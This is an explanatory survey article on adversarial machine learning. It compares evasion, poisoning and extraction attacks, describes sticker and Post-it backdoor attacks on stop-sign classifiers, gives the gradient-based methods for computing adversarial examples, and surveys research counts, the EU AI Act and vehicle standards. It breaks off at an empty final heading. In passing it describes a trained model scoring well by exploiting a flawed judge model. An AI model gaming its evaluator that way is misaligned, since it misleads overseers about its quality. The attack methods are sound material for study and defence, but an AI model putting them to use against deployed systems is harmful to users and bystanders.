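# Evasion, poisoning and extraction attacks on machine learning, and why safety work focuses on evasion

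## The three kinds of attack and what each attacker needs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems, and of defences against them. Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote down. A machine learning system works from patterns that a computer found in data, and this dependence on data gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. Researchers commonly sort the attacks into three kinds:

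- An evasion attack changes an input to a trained, running model so that the model gives a wrong output.
- A poisoning attack tampers with the training data, or with the model during training or supply, so that the resulting model misbehaves.
- An extraction attack uses a model's outputs to copy the model (model extraction) or to recover its training data (data extraction).

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) found a large literature, counting more than 11,354 references on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Safety work is the research and rules meant to stop AI systems from hurting people, so an attack matters to it when the attack can end in harm to someone. The three kinds of attack differ a good deal in how directly they lead to harm.

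### Training and deployment

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights (*w*). For a model that recognises road signs for a car, the input, *x*, is a photograph. The output is a list of probabilities, one for each type of sign, and the type with the highest probability is the model's answer. The weights determine how the model computes the probabilities from the photograph.

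In the training stage, the developer collects photographs and attaches the correct label, *y*, to each. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights, *w*, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, summed over all the examples. The developer checks the result on labelled photographs kept out of training, called the validation or test set. In the deployment stage, the weights stay fixed and the model classifies unlabelled photographs. Some systems, including some spam filters, keep training on new data while in use.

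*SoK*, a 2018 survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, traces the chain around a model that reads traffic signs for a car: the sign on the road, a camera, an image file, an array of numbers, the model, a set of probabilities and the car's brakes. An attack succeeds at the model level if it makes the model give the wrong output, and also at the system level if the car then does the wrong thing. Papernot and colleagues hold that a secure model is necessary but not sufficient for a secure system.

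Three terms from computer security describe what an attack violates. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. An attack on availability keeps legitimate users from getting useful or timely service. An attack on confidentiality exposes something the owner meant to keep secret, such as a model's weights or the patient records behind a diagnostic model.

### One stop sign, three attacks

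An evasion attacker changes the model's input, such as a road sign, and leaves the model and its training data alone. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers, shaped to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign. A classifier they had built took it for a Speed Limit 45 sign in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They chose road signs partly because an attacker who cannot get into a vehicle's systems may still be able to reach the objects it relies on. The attack violates integrity, and the experiment measured only model-level success.

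In symbols, the attacker looks for an input *x′* close to the real *x* such that *f(x′)* ≠ *y*, or such that *f(x′)* = *y\** if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer *y\**. Such an input is called an adversarial example. A close input can still be visibly different, as it is with the stickers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes the idea that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed as the main misconception about evasion. An attacker who wants to get past a system will make whatever change works best within the limits of the situation.

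The poisoning attacker tampers with the recogniser before it goes on the road. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who outsources the training or downloads a ready-made model. Acting as the malicious trainer, they made versions of the training photographs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on the stop sign, and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, so a user who tested it would have seen nothing wrong. But it mistook 90.3% of stop signs with the square for speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

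This kind of planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacker wants a model that meets the user's accuracy threshold on the user's validation set but gives a different answer from an honestly trained model on any input that carries the trigger. They also found that a backdoor can survive some retraining. After they retrained a backdoored model for American road signs to read Swedish ones, it scored 74.9% on clean photographs and 61.6% on photographs with the trigger.

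Some poisoners have the cruder aim of making a model unusable. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the filter SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. This is an attack on availability, because people switch off a filter that throws away their legitimate mail. A poisoner can also alter the model's weights directly instead of its training data, which the NIST taxonomy calls model poisoning.

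The extraction attacker copies a model by querying it, without changing the sign or the training photographs. Suppose a company sells access to its sign recogniser over the internet. The attacker submits photographs, keeps the answers, and trains a second model on the pairs. Engineers use much the same method, called distillation, on their own models to make a small model that behaves like a big one. In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran extraction attacks against commercial cloud services, including a Microsoft traffic-recognition service. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by Microsoft and Harvard researchers, cites a credit-risk model that researchers copied from the online service BigML within ten minutes, using 1,150 queries.

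Vassilev and colleagues report that extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible, and that even reconstructing a functionally equivalent one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Attackers therefore settle for approximations, which may be good enough for a rival who wants a cheap substitute or an attacker who wants a model to practise on.

Data extraction targets the training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used a person's name and access to a model to reconstruct the person's face well enough for online workers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. A weaker form, membership inference, only establishes whether a given record was in the training set. This can still be harmful if the training set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease. Both model extraction and data extraction violate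 confidentiality.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) defined it as a profile of attackers' motivation and capabilities, and assumed that the attacker knows the training algorithm. Biggio and Roli treated knowledge as a separate dimension and split it into four parts: the training data, the features (the properties of the input that the model uses), the learning algorithm, and the trained weights.

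A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but neither the data nor the weights. This attacker gathers similar data, trains a surrogate model to stand in for the target, and prepares the attack on it. An attack prepared on a surrogate and used against a different model is called a transfer attack. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Biggio and Roli add that no attacker is completely ignorant. For example, someone attacking a sign recogniser knows that it takes pixels as input and that its developer trained it on pictures of signs.

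There are two reasons to study white-box attacks, even if a vandal with stickers seems unlikely to have full knowledge of a vehicle's model. The usual one, given by Vassilev and colleagues, is that a defence should be tested against the worst case. Eykholt and colleagues give a more practical one, which is that an attacker can extract a close approximation of the model and then work on that approximation with full knowledge. According to NIST, researchers used a similar method to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint, training their own model and using what they learned from it against the real system. An evasion attacker doesn't always need a copy, though. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

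Authors draw the lines between white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks differently. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has *some* information about the model or its training data, which would include much of what NIST calls grey-box. Siva Kumar and colleagues call an attack white-box even if the attacker knows only the algorithm. Readers comparing success rates for "white-box" attacks across papers should check what each attacker knew.

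Attackers differ in capability as well as knowledge. For attacks on training, Papernot and colleagues rank attackers from weaker to stronger by whether they can read the training data, inject new examples, modify existing ones, or corrupt the learning algorithm. By this ranking, the spammer who gets a few messages into a filter's training set is one of the weaker attackers, and the dishonest training firm in *BadNets* is one of the strongest kind.

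The following table compares the three threat models in their usual forms.

| | Evasion | Poisoning | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of attack | Deployment | Training, retraining or supply | Deployment |
| Access needed | The object or file that the model will read | Part of the training data, the training process, or the channel that delivers the model; for a backdoor, the live input too | The query interface |
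| Knowledge needed | Anything from full knowledge to answers only | Little for crude mislabelling; often more for optimised attacks | Usually answers only |
| Delay before harm | None: the wrong output comes at once | Until the model is in use and, for a backdoor, until someone presents the trigger | Short for the owner's secrets; other people come to harm only through a further attack |
| Persistence | As long as the altered input is in front of the model | As long as the model, or a model built from it, stays in use | Indefinite: the attacker keeps the copy |
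| Who suffers | Users of the system and bystanders | The same people, and anyone who builds on the model | The model's owner and the people in the training data |
| Can the defender undo it? | Yes for one input; only partly for the underlying weakness | Sometimes, after detection, by retraining or repairing the model | No; the defender can only restrict further queries |

A road crew can peel the stickers off a stop sign in a minute, but the classifier remains just as easy to fool with new ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe designing models that resist evasion and stay accurate as an open problem. Poisoning is hard to notice because a backdoored model passes the tests that would normally prompt a search. Once a defender has found a backdoor, the NIST taxonomy lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as repairs, but the Swedish experiment suggests that light retraining may leave the backdoor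 partly intact. To counter extraction, a defender can cap the number of queries or watch for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues expect motivated and well-resourced attackers to find a way around these measures, and a cap does nothing about a model that has already been copied.

The delay between poisoning a model and seeing the effect can also make the cause harder to trace. If a car misreads a sign with stickers on it, an investigator can inspect the sign, but a backdoor may have been planted months earlier, through a dataset or download the investigator doesn't know about.

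### From causative attacks to the NIST taxonomy

The classification predates the current wave of AI and came out of spam filtering and network security. Biggio and Roli date the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email would fool a simple filter while leaving the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon after.

Two years later Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set out a general scheme. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that sorts network traffic into normal and hostile. They described attacks along three axes:

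- Influence. A causative attack alters training through influence over the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works by probing the system or analysing it offline.
- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of inputs, while an indiscriminate attack will take any error in a broad class.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets hostile traffic classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of both sorts that the system becomes unusable.

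Barreno and colleagues' 2006 taxonomy has no class for stolen secrets, so extraction has no obvious place in it. But they described exploratory attacks, which try to discover information about the state of the learner, and explained how an attacker could send repeated probes to map which inputs a system accepts. This is close to what later authors call model extraction, though in 2006 its purpose was to get an intrusion through.

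In their 2010 version, Barreno and colleagues kept the three axes, which have two options each and so give at least eight classes of attack, and used a spam filter to illustrate them. In a causative integrity attack, the spammer rearranges the words of a planned sales pitch into a harmless message and sends that first. A filter that only counts words learns to treat them as harmless and then lets the real pitch through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer pads junk mail with words from normal business email, so that the filter starts to block normal business email. In an exploratory integrity attack, the spammer just disguises the message. The definition of "exploratory" also shifted slightly, from finding things out towards exploiting a classifier's mistakes.

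By 2017 the plainer names had won. Biggio and Roli note that people more commonly know causative and exploratory attacks as poisoning and evasion, and they arranged the field in a grid of goals against capabilities:

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy or confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of test data | Evasion | (empty) | Model extraction, model inversion |
| Control of training data | Poisoning that allows later intrusions, such as backdoors | Poisoning that maximises errors | (empty) |

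This table shows the familiar three-part scheme, with secrecy now in its own column. Later research describes attacks that fit the two empty cells. Vassilev and colleagues report work in which attackers poison the training data to learn more from the finished model's answers, for example what share of the training records has some sensitive attribute. These attacks belong in the bottom-right cell. Energy-latency attacks, described below, belong in the top row under availability.

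The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 covers predictive AI, meaning models that output a label or a number, and has a separate scheme for generative AI. For predictive AI it keeps three attacker objectives, which it names availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. It then replaces the two rows of the older grid with six attacker capabilities:

- Training data control: inserting or changing training examples.
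- Model control: changing the model's parameters.
- Testing data control: changing the inputs to the deployed model, as the stickers do.
- Label limit: a restriction on the attacker, who can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels.
- Source code control: changing the learning algorithm or the software libraries behind it.
- Query access: sending inputs and receiving predictions.

Unlike the other items on the list, label limit describes something the attacker cannot do, but the distinction is useful in practice. Someone who uploads malicious files to a public virus-scanning service, for example, controls the files but not their labels, which other people's software assigns.

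The longer list separates attackers whom the older grid grouped under "training data". In *BadNets* the outside trainer can add examples, choose their labels, rewrite the training procedure and set the weights by hand. The spammer in the 2010 examples can only send email and hope that the filter learns from it. NIST's diagram places evasion under integrity, model extraction under privacy, and poisoning under both integrity and availability, so the three kinds of attack do not correspond one to one with the three objectives.

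### Where the names differ

NIST's third class, "privacy", includes model extraction as well as attacks on personal data. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the more usual word in cybersecurity, but they chose "privacy" because their own field tends to use it for both the theft of a model's weights and leaks of training data. Papernot and colleagues instead added privacy as a fourth property alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability.

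Model extraction goes by many names. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey whose preferred term is "model stealing", lists reverse-engineering, copy, duplication, mimicking and model approximation attacks as equivalents. It also lists "exploratory attack", a term that Biggio and Roli equate with evasion. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives similar synonyms and defines the class more broadly to include side channels, such as hardware timing signals, and unauthorised access to a vehicle's model, as well as queries through an interface.

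Siva Kumar and colleagues use "model inversion" to mean recovering private features or training data, and give a reconstructed face as an example. In this sense, inversion is a form of data extraction and is different from model theft, although the two terms often appear together. The researchers call evasion a "perturbation attack" and list adversarial examples on physical objects separately.

Unlike the other schemes, theirs also records whether the attacker breaks any traditional rule of access. They count perturbation, poisoning and model stealing as breaking no such rule, because the attacker sends the system the same sort of traffic as any other user, but they say that a malicious provider who plants a backdoor does break one, as does anyone who tampers with a model during download. A lawyer might therefore classify these attacks differently from an engineer, and separate backdoors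 from ordinary data poisoning.

Even "targeted" has two meanings. Barreno and colleagues used it for an attack on a particular input, but much of the work on adversarial examples, including the sticker paper, uses it for an attack that aims for a particular wrong answer. Biggio and Roli distinguish the two as attack specificity and error specificity.

### Backdoors and energy-latency attacks

Most attacks in the NIST taxonomy happen either during training or during deployment. A backdoor attack needs both stages, because the attacker has to get the association into the model during training and someone later has to put the trigger in front of the camera. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

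A stop sign used in a backdoor attack looks much like one used in an evasion attack, since both have something stuck on them and the model misreads both. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas their own attack puts the flaw into the model. An evasion attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to fool a clean model, and has to use whatever the search finds. A backdoor attacker picks the pattern in advance and can choose something as ordinary as a Post-it. An engineer who examined only the sign could not easily tell which attack had happened, but the two need different remedies. A clean model needs to become more robust, while a backdoored one needs to be replaced or repaired, and its source investigated.

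Energy-latency attacks fit none of the three kinds. The attacker sends a running model inputs that make it use more energy or take longer to answer. As in evasion, the attacker manipulates only the live input, but the model's answer may still be correct. The attack doesn't change the training data or the weights, and it reveals no secrets. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks under availability and note that they need only black-box access and that researchers have built them for neural networks in both vision and language tasks. The 2010 scheme included a similar category, exploratory attacks on availability, with the example of a spammer who floods a victim's inbox, but the 2017 grid left that cell empty.

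Measuring accuracy will not reveal an attack of this sort. A sign recogniser that correctly reports a stop sign only after the car has entered the junction would still score perfectly. Papernot and colleagues had already noted that availability is ill defined for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the system and environment in which the model operates.

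## How far safety research and safety rules concentrate on evasion

Only some safety work concentrates on evasion. Research on machines that can injure people, especially self-driving cars, studies evasion far more than the other attacks. Research on the reliability and alignment of general AI systems (alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend) treats evasion as a serious problem but also covers backdoors. The European Union's AI Act names all three kinds of attack in one sentence, without giving priority to any of them.

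### Counts by type of attack

Between 2019 and 2021, the four leading computer security conferences published 88 papers on attacking machine learning systems or defending them. Just over half dealt mainly with evasion. About a fifth dealt with poisoning, another fifth with membership inference and a tenth with model stealing. The last two are both forms of extraction, and together they were the subject of more papers than poisoning. Evasion's share fell while poisoning's rose, especially in 2021. These figures leave out papers on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and any one of them could poison it, so they probably understate the interest in poisoning.

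The imbalance is greater in research on driving. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists 11 evasion papers, three poisoning papers and no extraction papers on the models inside self-driving cars. In one of the poisoning papers, a poisoned model removed raindrops from camera images as intended but also turned the red traffic lights in them green.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covers only papers that reported success against the whole system, not just the model. The search returned 9,748 papers, of which 21 met this criterion. Evasion was the most common type of attack, and only three of the 21 papers involved tampering at the training stage. Extraction could not have appeared, because the researchers sorted attacks into poisoning and evasion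 only.

A review's search terms also affect which attacks it finds. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 papers from 2019 to 2025 on attacks against vehicle perception, the part of the system that interprets sensor data. It found spoofing, adversarial examples, denial of service and poisoning. Spoofing feeds a sensor false signals, such as laser pulses that make it report an obstacle that isn't there. It is closely related to evasion because it changes the live input. The review's listed search terms include spoofing of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), but not poisoning, backdoors or model theft.

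Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and elsewhere did look at all three kinds. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) rated attacks by how close they had come to a real vehicle:

- Level I: the attack works on a type of algorithm that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection.
- Level II: it works on a relevant task, such as reading traffic signs.
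- Level III: it works in a vehicle or on a similar testbed.
- Level IV: someone has reported it affecting a vehicle on the road.

They found few poisoning studies on systems used in vehicles, apart from those on backdoors, and few studies of any kind on stealing models or data from these systems. They knew of no poisoning incident and no report of a model stolen from a vehicle. But the evasion attacks they selected were not much closer to happening in real traffic, with four at level II and one at level III, and the real-world incidents they listed beside these attacks were probably accidents. Evasion's lead is therefore much clearer in the number of studies than in evidence from actual traffic.

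Some more recent work on driving also covers backdoors. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark for testing driving systems in dangerous situations, includes them alongside digital and physical adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), however, reviews only evasion.

For language models, the available counts are harder to use. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) examined 932 papers on attacks against these models, published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. It covered only attacks on running models and used software instructed to reject training-phase techniques, so its counts cannot show how much attention poisoning gets by comparison.

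### Safety, security and the research agendas

Not everyone would call this research safety work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attack. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption. But someone who alters the message on purpose can recompute the checksum to match, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

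By this definition, evasion, poisoning and extraction all belong to security, and safety research concentrates on none of them. Lin and colleagues accept that safety and security depend on each other, since an attacker who hijacks a car can cause a crash. Safety work in the broad sense therefore has to include some security work.

Evasion is the hardest of the three attacks to treat as purely a security problem. A sign recogniser may fail because of a vandal's stickers or because of snow, and its engineers have to account for both. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that many AI engineers regard adversarial examples as a performance problem more than a security one, a view that nobody is likely to take of a stolen model.

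The agendas for general AI have moved towards the broader meaning of safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) centred on accidents and, as Lin and colleagues note, treated security as a separate but closely related field. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) included deliberate attacks. It placed adversarial examples under robustness, together with rare and extreme events, and backdoors under monitoring, as an example of hidden behaviour that developers need ways to discover. Model extraction had no heading of its own.

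These placements lead to different research. Robustness research tries to make a model answer correctly on hostile input, while monitoring research looks for ways to find anything unwanted that a finished model may already contain. A reader who looked only at the robustness chapter would conclude that the agenda was about evasion and miss that it also covers backdoors.

FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation, argues that evasion matters even when there is no attacker. Many alignment methods use one model to score another's outputs, then train the second model to get higher scores. If the judging model has weaknesses, training can lead the other model to produce outputs that score well only because the judge is wrong about them. The training process then does what an evasion attacker does, although no one intends an attack. FAR AI concludes that alignment methods of this kind are unreliable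 for as long as models remain easy to fool. This is also a problem for definitions of evasion based on intent, because the failure is accidental but comes from the same weakness that attackers exploit.

Agendas from 2025 tend to sort problems by the source of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts malicious use as a safety matter, as Lin and colleagues point out. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Such a scheme does not single out evasion, since someone intent on misuse might trick a model, tamper with it or copy it.

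### Laws and standards

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (or "model evasion"), confidentiality attacks and model flaws, without ranking them. An introductory recital adds membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model.

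None of this binds providers yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval regulations, and the Commission must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes detailed rules under those regulations. So the one legal text that lists the three attacks together does not apply directly to cars, even though much of the research on evasion has been about them.

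Vehicle makers also follow technical standards, two of which divide the subject much as Lin and colleagues would. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and AI in road vehicles. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, it stresses the link between model errors and failures of the whole system, and the need to understand which kinds of input matter for safety. That approach suits evasion well because it traces a bad input through a wrong output to a dangerous manoeuvre, but it applies equally to inputs degraded by fog or a dirty lens.

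ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering from a vehicle's design to its decommissioning. A manufacturer has to identify threats, estimate how feasible each attack is, and rate the possible damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy. The standard does not prescribe particular defences. This analysis can cover a backdoored model from a supplier as easily as an adversarial sticker on a road sign. It can also cover a stolen model, though the damage would mostly be financial. Fernández Llorca and colleagues caution that existing vehicle cybersecurity standards may not apply to AI components.

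Their own proposal for security audits ranks evasion below backdoors and leaks of sensitive information, and puts model extraction last. They would check every production model for known backdoors, and would require a check wherever users' sensitive information might leak. They call an evasion audit useful, partly because it also measures the model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it. An audit for model extraction would be optional, since they regard the theft of a model as the company's own concern.

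### Why researchers choose evasion

Some researchers focus on evasion because they think it is the most likely attack. Deng and colleagues point out that an attacker could make malicious stickers and paste them anywhere, while poisoning might need a corporate spy with access to the training data. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also suggest that evasion is more common because access to a dataset before training is "hard to achieve in the real world".

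This reason carries less weight because many published evasion attacks need white-box access. Deng and colleagues set out to cover black-box attacks, which they considered more realistic, yet five of the 11 evasion papers they list assume white-box access. Most of the attacks that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed also need it. They concede that this makes the attacks less realistic unless the model leaks or the attacker has a very good surrogate. Although the sticker is easy to paste, an attacker may need information to design it that a manufacturer guards as closely as its training data.

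Other authors say only that evasion is the most studied attack. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) call evasion the most common attack "and thus the most-studied", and give its share of all attacks as their reason for focusing on it. *When AI reviews science* (2026), a paper on automated peer review, still describes evasion as the most studied type. The reasoning is circular, because each paper that studies evasion because most others do adds to that majority.

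Terminology helps sustain the focus on evasion. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classifies poisoning as an adversarial attack but then, "for simplicity", uses the term for evasion alone. A newcomer who reads a survey of "adversarial attacks" may well think evasion is the only kind.

Evasion is also cheap to study. Pan and Zufelt wanted to know whether the size and contrast of images affect how easily a model can be fooled. They needed five public image datasets, four graphics processors and a handful of published attack methods. The simplest of these, the fast gradient sign method, makes an adversarial example in one step:

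*x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y))*

Here *L* is the loss, and its gradient with respect to *x* shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount, *ε*, in the direction that increases the error. It does not change the weights, *w*, so a researcher can download a trained model and attack thousands of images without training anything.

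A poisoning experiment takes more work than an evasion experiment because the researcher has to train a model on the altered data before seeing any effect. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that poisoning is also technically harder, because the attacker has to steer a model that is still changing in response to the data, whereas an evasion attacker works against a fixed model.

Pan and Zufelt also say that they chose white-box attacks to make their results easier to compare with existing literature. Public datasets and standard methods allow such comparisons, but they also encourage researchers to choose problems that fit them. Of the 88 conference papers from 2019 to 2021, 63% used image data and only a fifth experimented on real systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared such research with the answers of 271 industrial practitioners and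 found that it often assumes attackers have access to more information than they usually would in practice.

Driving researchers inherited these habits. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues observe that researchers usually attack image-processing networks, for which many ready-made attacks exist, and run most experiments in simulators, which is cheaper and faster than testing on real cars and endangers nobody.

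The history of computer vision probably also contributes to the focus on evasion. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the works cited in 16 surveys into attacks and defences. Among papers from the three main computer vision conferences, attacks outnumbered defences by between 4.64 and 17 to one, while at NeurIPS, a leading general machine learning conference, defences were slightly ahead. Zhang attributes the skew in vision to the long influence of adversarial examples, which became a central way of exposing weaknesses in image models. The ratios compare attacks with defences, not evasion with poisoning, so they support the historical explanation only indirectly. Zhang also describes an incentive that favours any well-established attack. Researchers can try it on each new model, and one new failure is often enough for a publication, whereas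 a defence has to work across many models and datasets and against attackers who adapt to it.

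## Why evasion is put first

Researchers who put evasion first argue that more people can carry it out than any other attack, and that it takes effect immediately, sometimes before a person can check what the machine is doing. They add that nobody knows how to fully fix the underlying weakness.

### Access and speed

An evasion attacker only has to put something where a sensor will pick it up, while a poisoner has to reach the developer's data, training process or supply chain. A street camera records whatever stands in front of it, and a microphone picks up any sound played nearby. The owner can't shut off these inputs, because the system depends on them. Vassilev and colleagues similarly call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they go through interfaces that are already open for normal use.

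Some attackers don't have to touch the object. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates invasive attacks, in which the attacker sticks a printed patch on an object or camouflages it, from non-invasive ones, in which the attacker shines light on the object from a distance. Unlike a patch, the light doesn't stay behind as evidence.

Because evasion takes effect as soon as the model reads the input, a person may have no time to step in, though this depends on the system. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) that sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers who examined 4,600 of these cases found 100 adversarial examples. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* that autonomous vehicles replace human decisions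 with decisions based on sensor input. A car can't wait for an analyst, so a wrong steering or braking decision may take effect before a passenger notices.

But reaching the input is easier than knowing how to change it. The attacker in Chernikova and colleagues' experiment controls one of the car's internal computers, alters camera images before they reach the steering model, and knows everything about that model. Even so, computing an altered image took about 5 seconds for one model and 25 for another. A passer-by has none of these advantages and would have to prepare a pattern that works on images the camera has not yet taken.

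Such patterns exist, at least for images. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most images an attacker adds them to and that carry over from one network design to another.

### Computing the change

For an attacker who knows the weights, finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. Training adjusts the weights, *w*, to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

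*maximise L(w, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε*

Here *δ* is the change to the input, *‖δ‖∞* is the largest change to any feature, and *ε* is the limit on *‖δ‖∞*. In an image, a feature is the brightness of one pixel in one colour. A common limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Some researchers instead limit the Euclidean length of the change, *‖δ‖₂*, which permits large changes to a few pixels. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, *y\**, minimises the loss for *y\** rather than maximising it for *y*.

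A simple linear model shows how tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose that a sign recogniser has 10,000 features, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. A photograph of a stop sign scores 3. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.01, and does best by using the full 0.01 every time, lowering the features with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. If the average weight has a size of 0.05, the score falls by

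*ε × m × n = 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5*

where *m* is the average weight size and *n* the number of features. The score drops from 3 to −2 and the answer flips. In fact, any change above 0.006 per feature would have been enough.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The limit on how much each feature can change stays the same however many features there are, but the total effect grows with their number. With only 100 features, the same attack would move the score by 0.05.

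Random noise has far less effect because most of it cancels out. If every weight in the example is 0.05 in size and the changes go up or down at random, the score typically moves by about 0.05, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A developer who tests a model with random noise will learn little about its resistance to attack. Training on noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly altered images of handwritten digits, and the networks still misread 86% to 90% of the adversarial ones.

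In a deep network, which has no single weight for each feature, the gradient of the loss plays a similar role. The fast gradient sign method uses it to alter the input in a single step. When Goodfellow and colleagues used the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes to the digits were visible, but people could still read them. Changing a photograph by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record was enough to alter a large network's answer.

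A single step relies on the gradient staying much the same along the way, which in a deep network it may not do. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps instead:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every feature a small amount, *α*, in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Pull back any feature that has gone beyond the limit.
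4. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then try again from other random starting points and keep the best result.

One step of the method is

*xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, xᵗ, y))]*

where *Π* stands for the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses came out close together. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. The method has since become a standard way both to attack models and to train them.

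The linear example may explain deep networks only in part. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version. It found that the path between the two images crosses many of the network's separate linear pieces, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The fast gradient sign method works anyway, so the example is better read as an account of how small changes add up than as a full theory.

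A more recent explanation is that networks accept far too many images as examples of a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values each. Real photographs of one class, such as cats, vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways. But the images that an ordinary network confidently labelled as cats varied in about 3,060, and many of them looked like noise to a person. A set that large fills almost the whole space of possible images, so a picture of a dog is nearly always close to an image that the network labels as a cat.

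Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that those more resistant to attack accepted a less varied set of images. This correlation doesn't establish that shrinking the set would fix the vulnerability. Even the most resistant networks accepted a set far more varied than real photographs.

### Attacks without the weights

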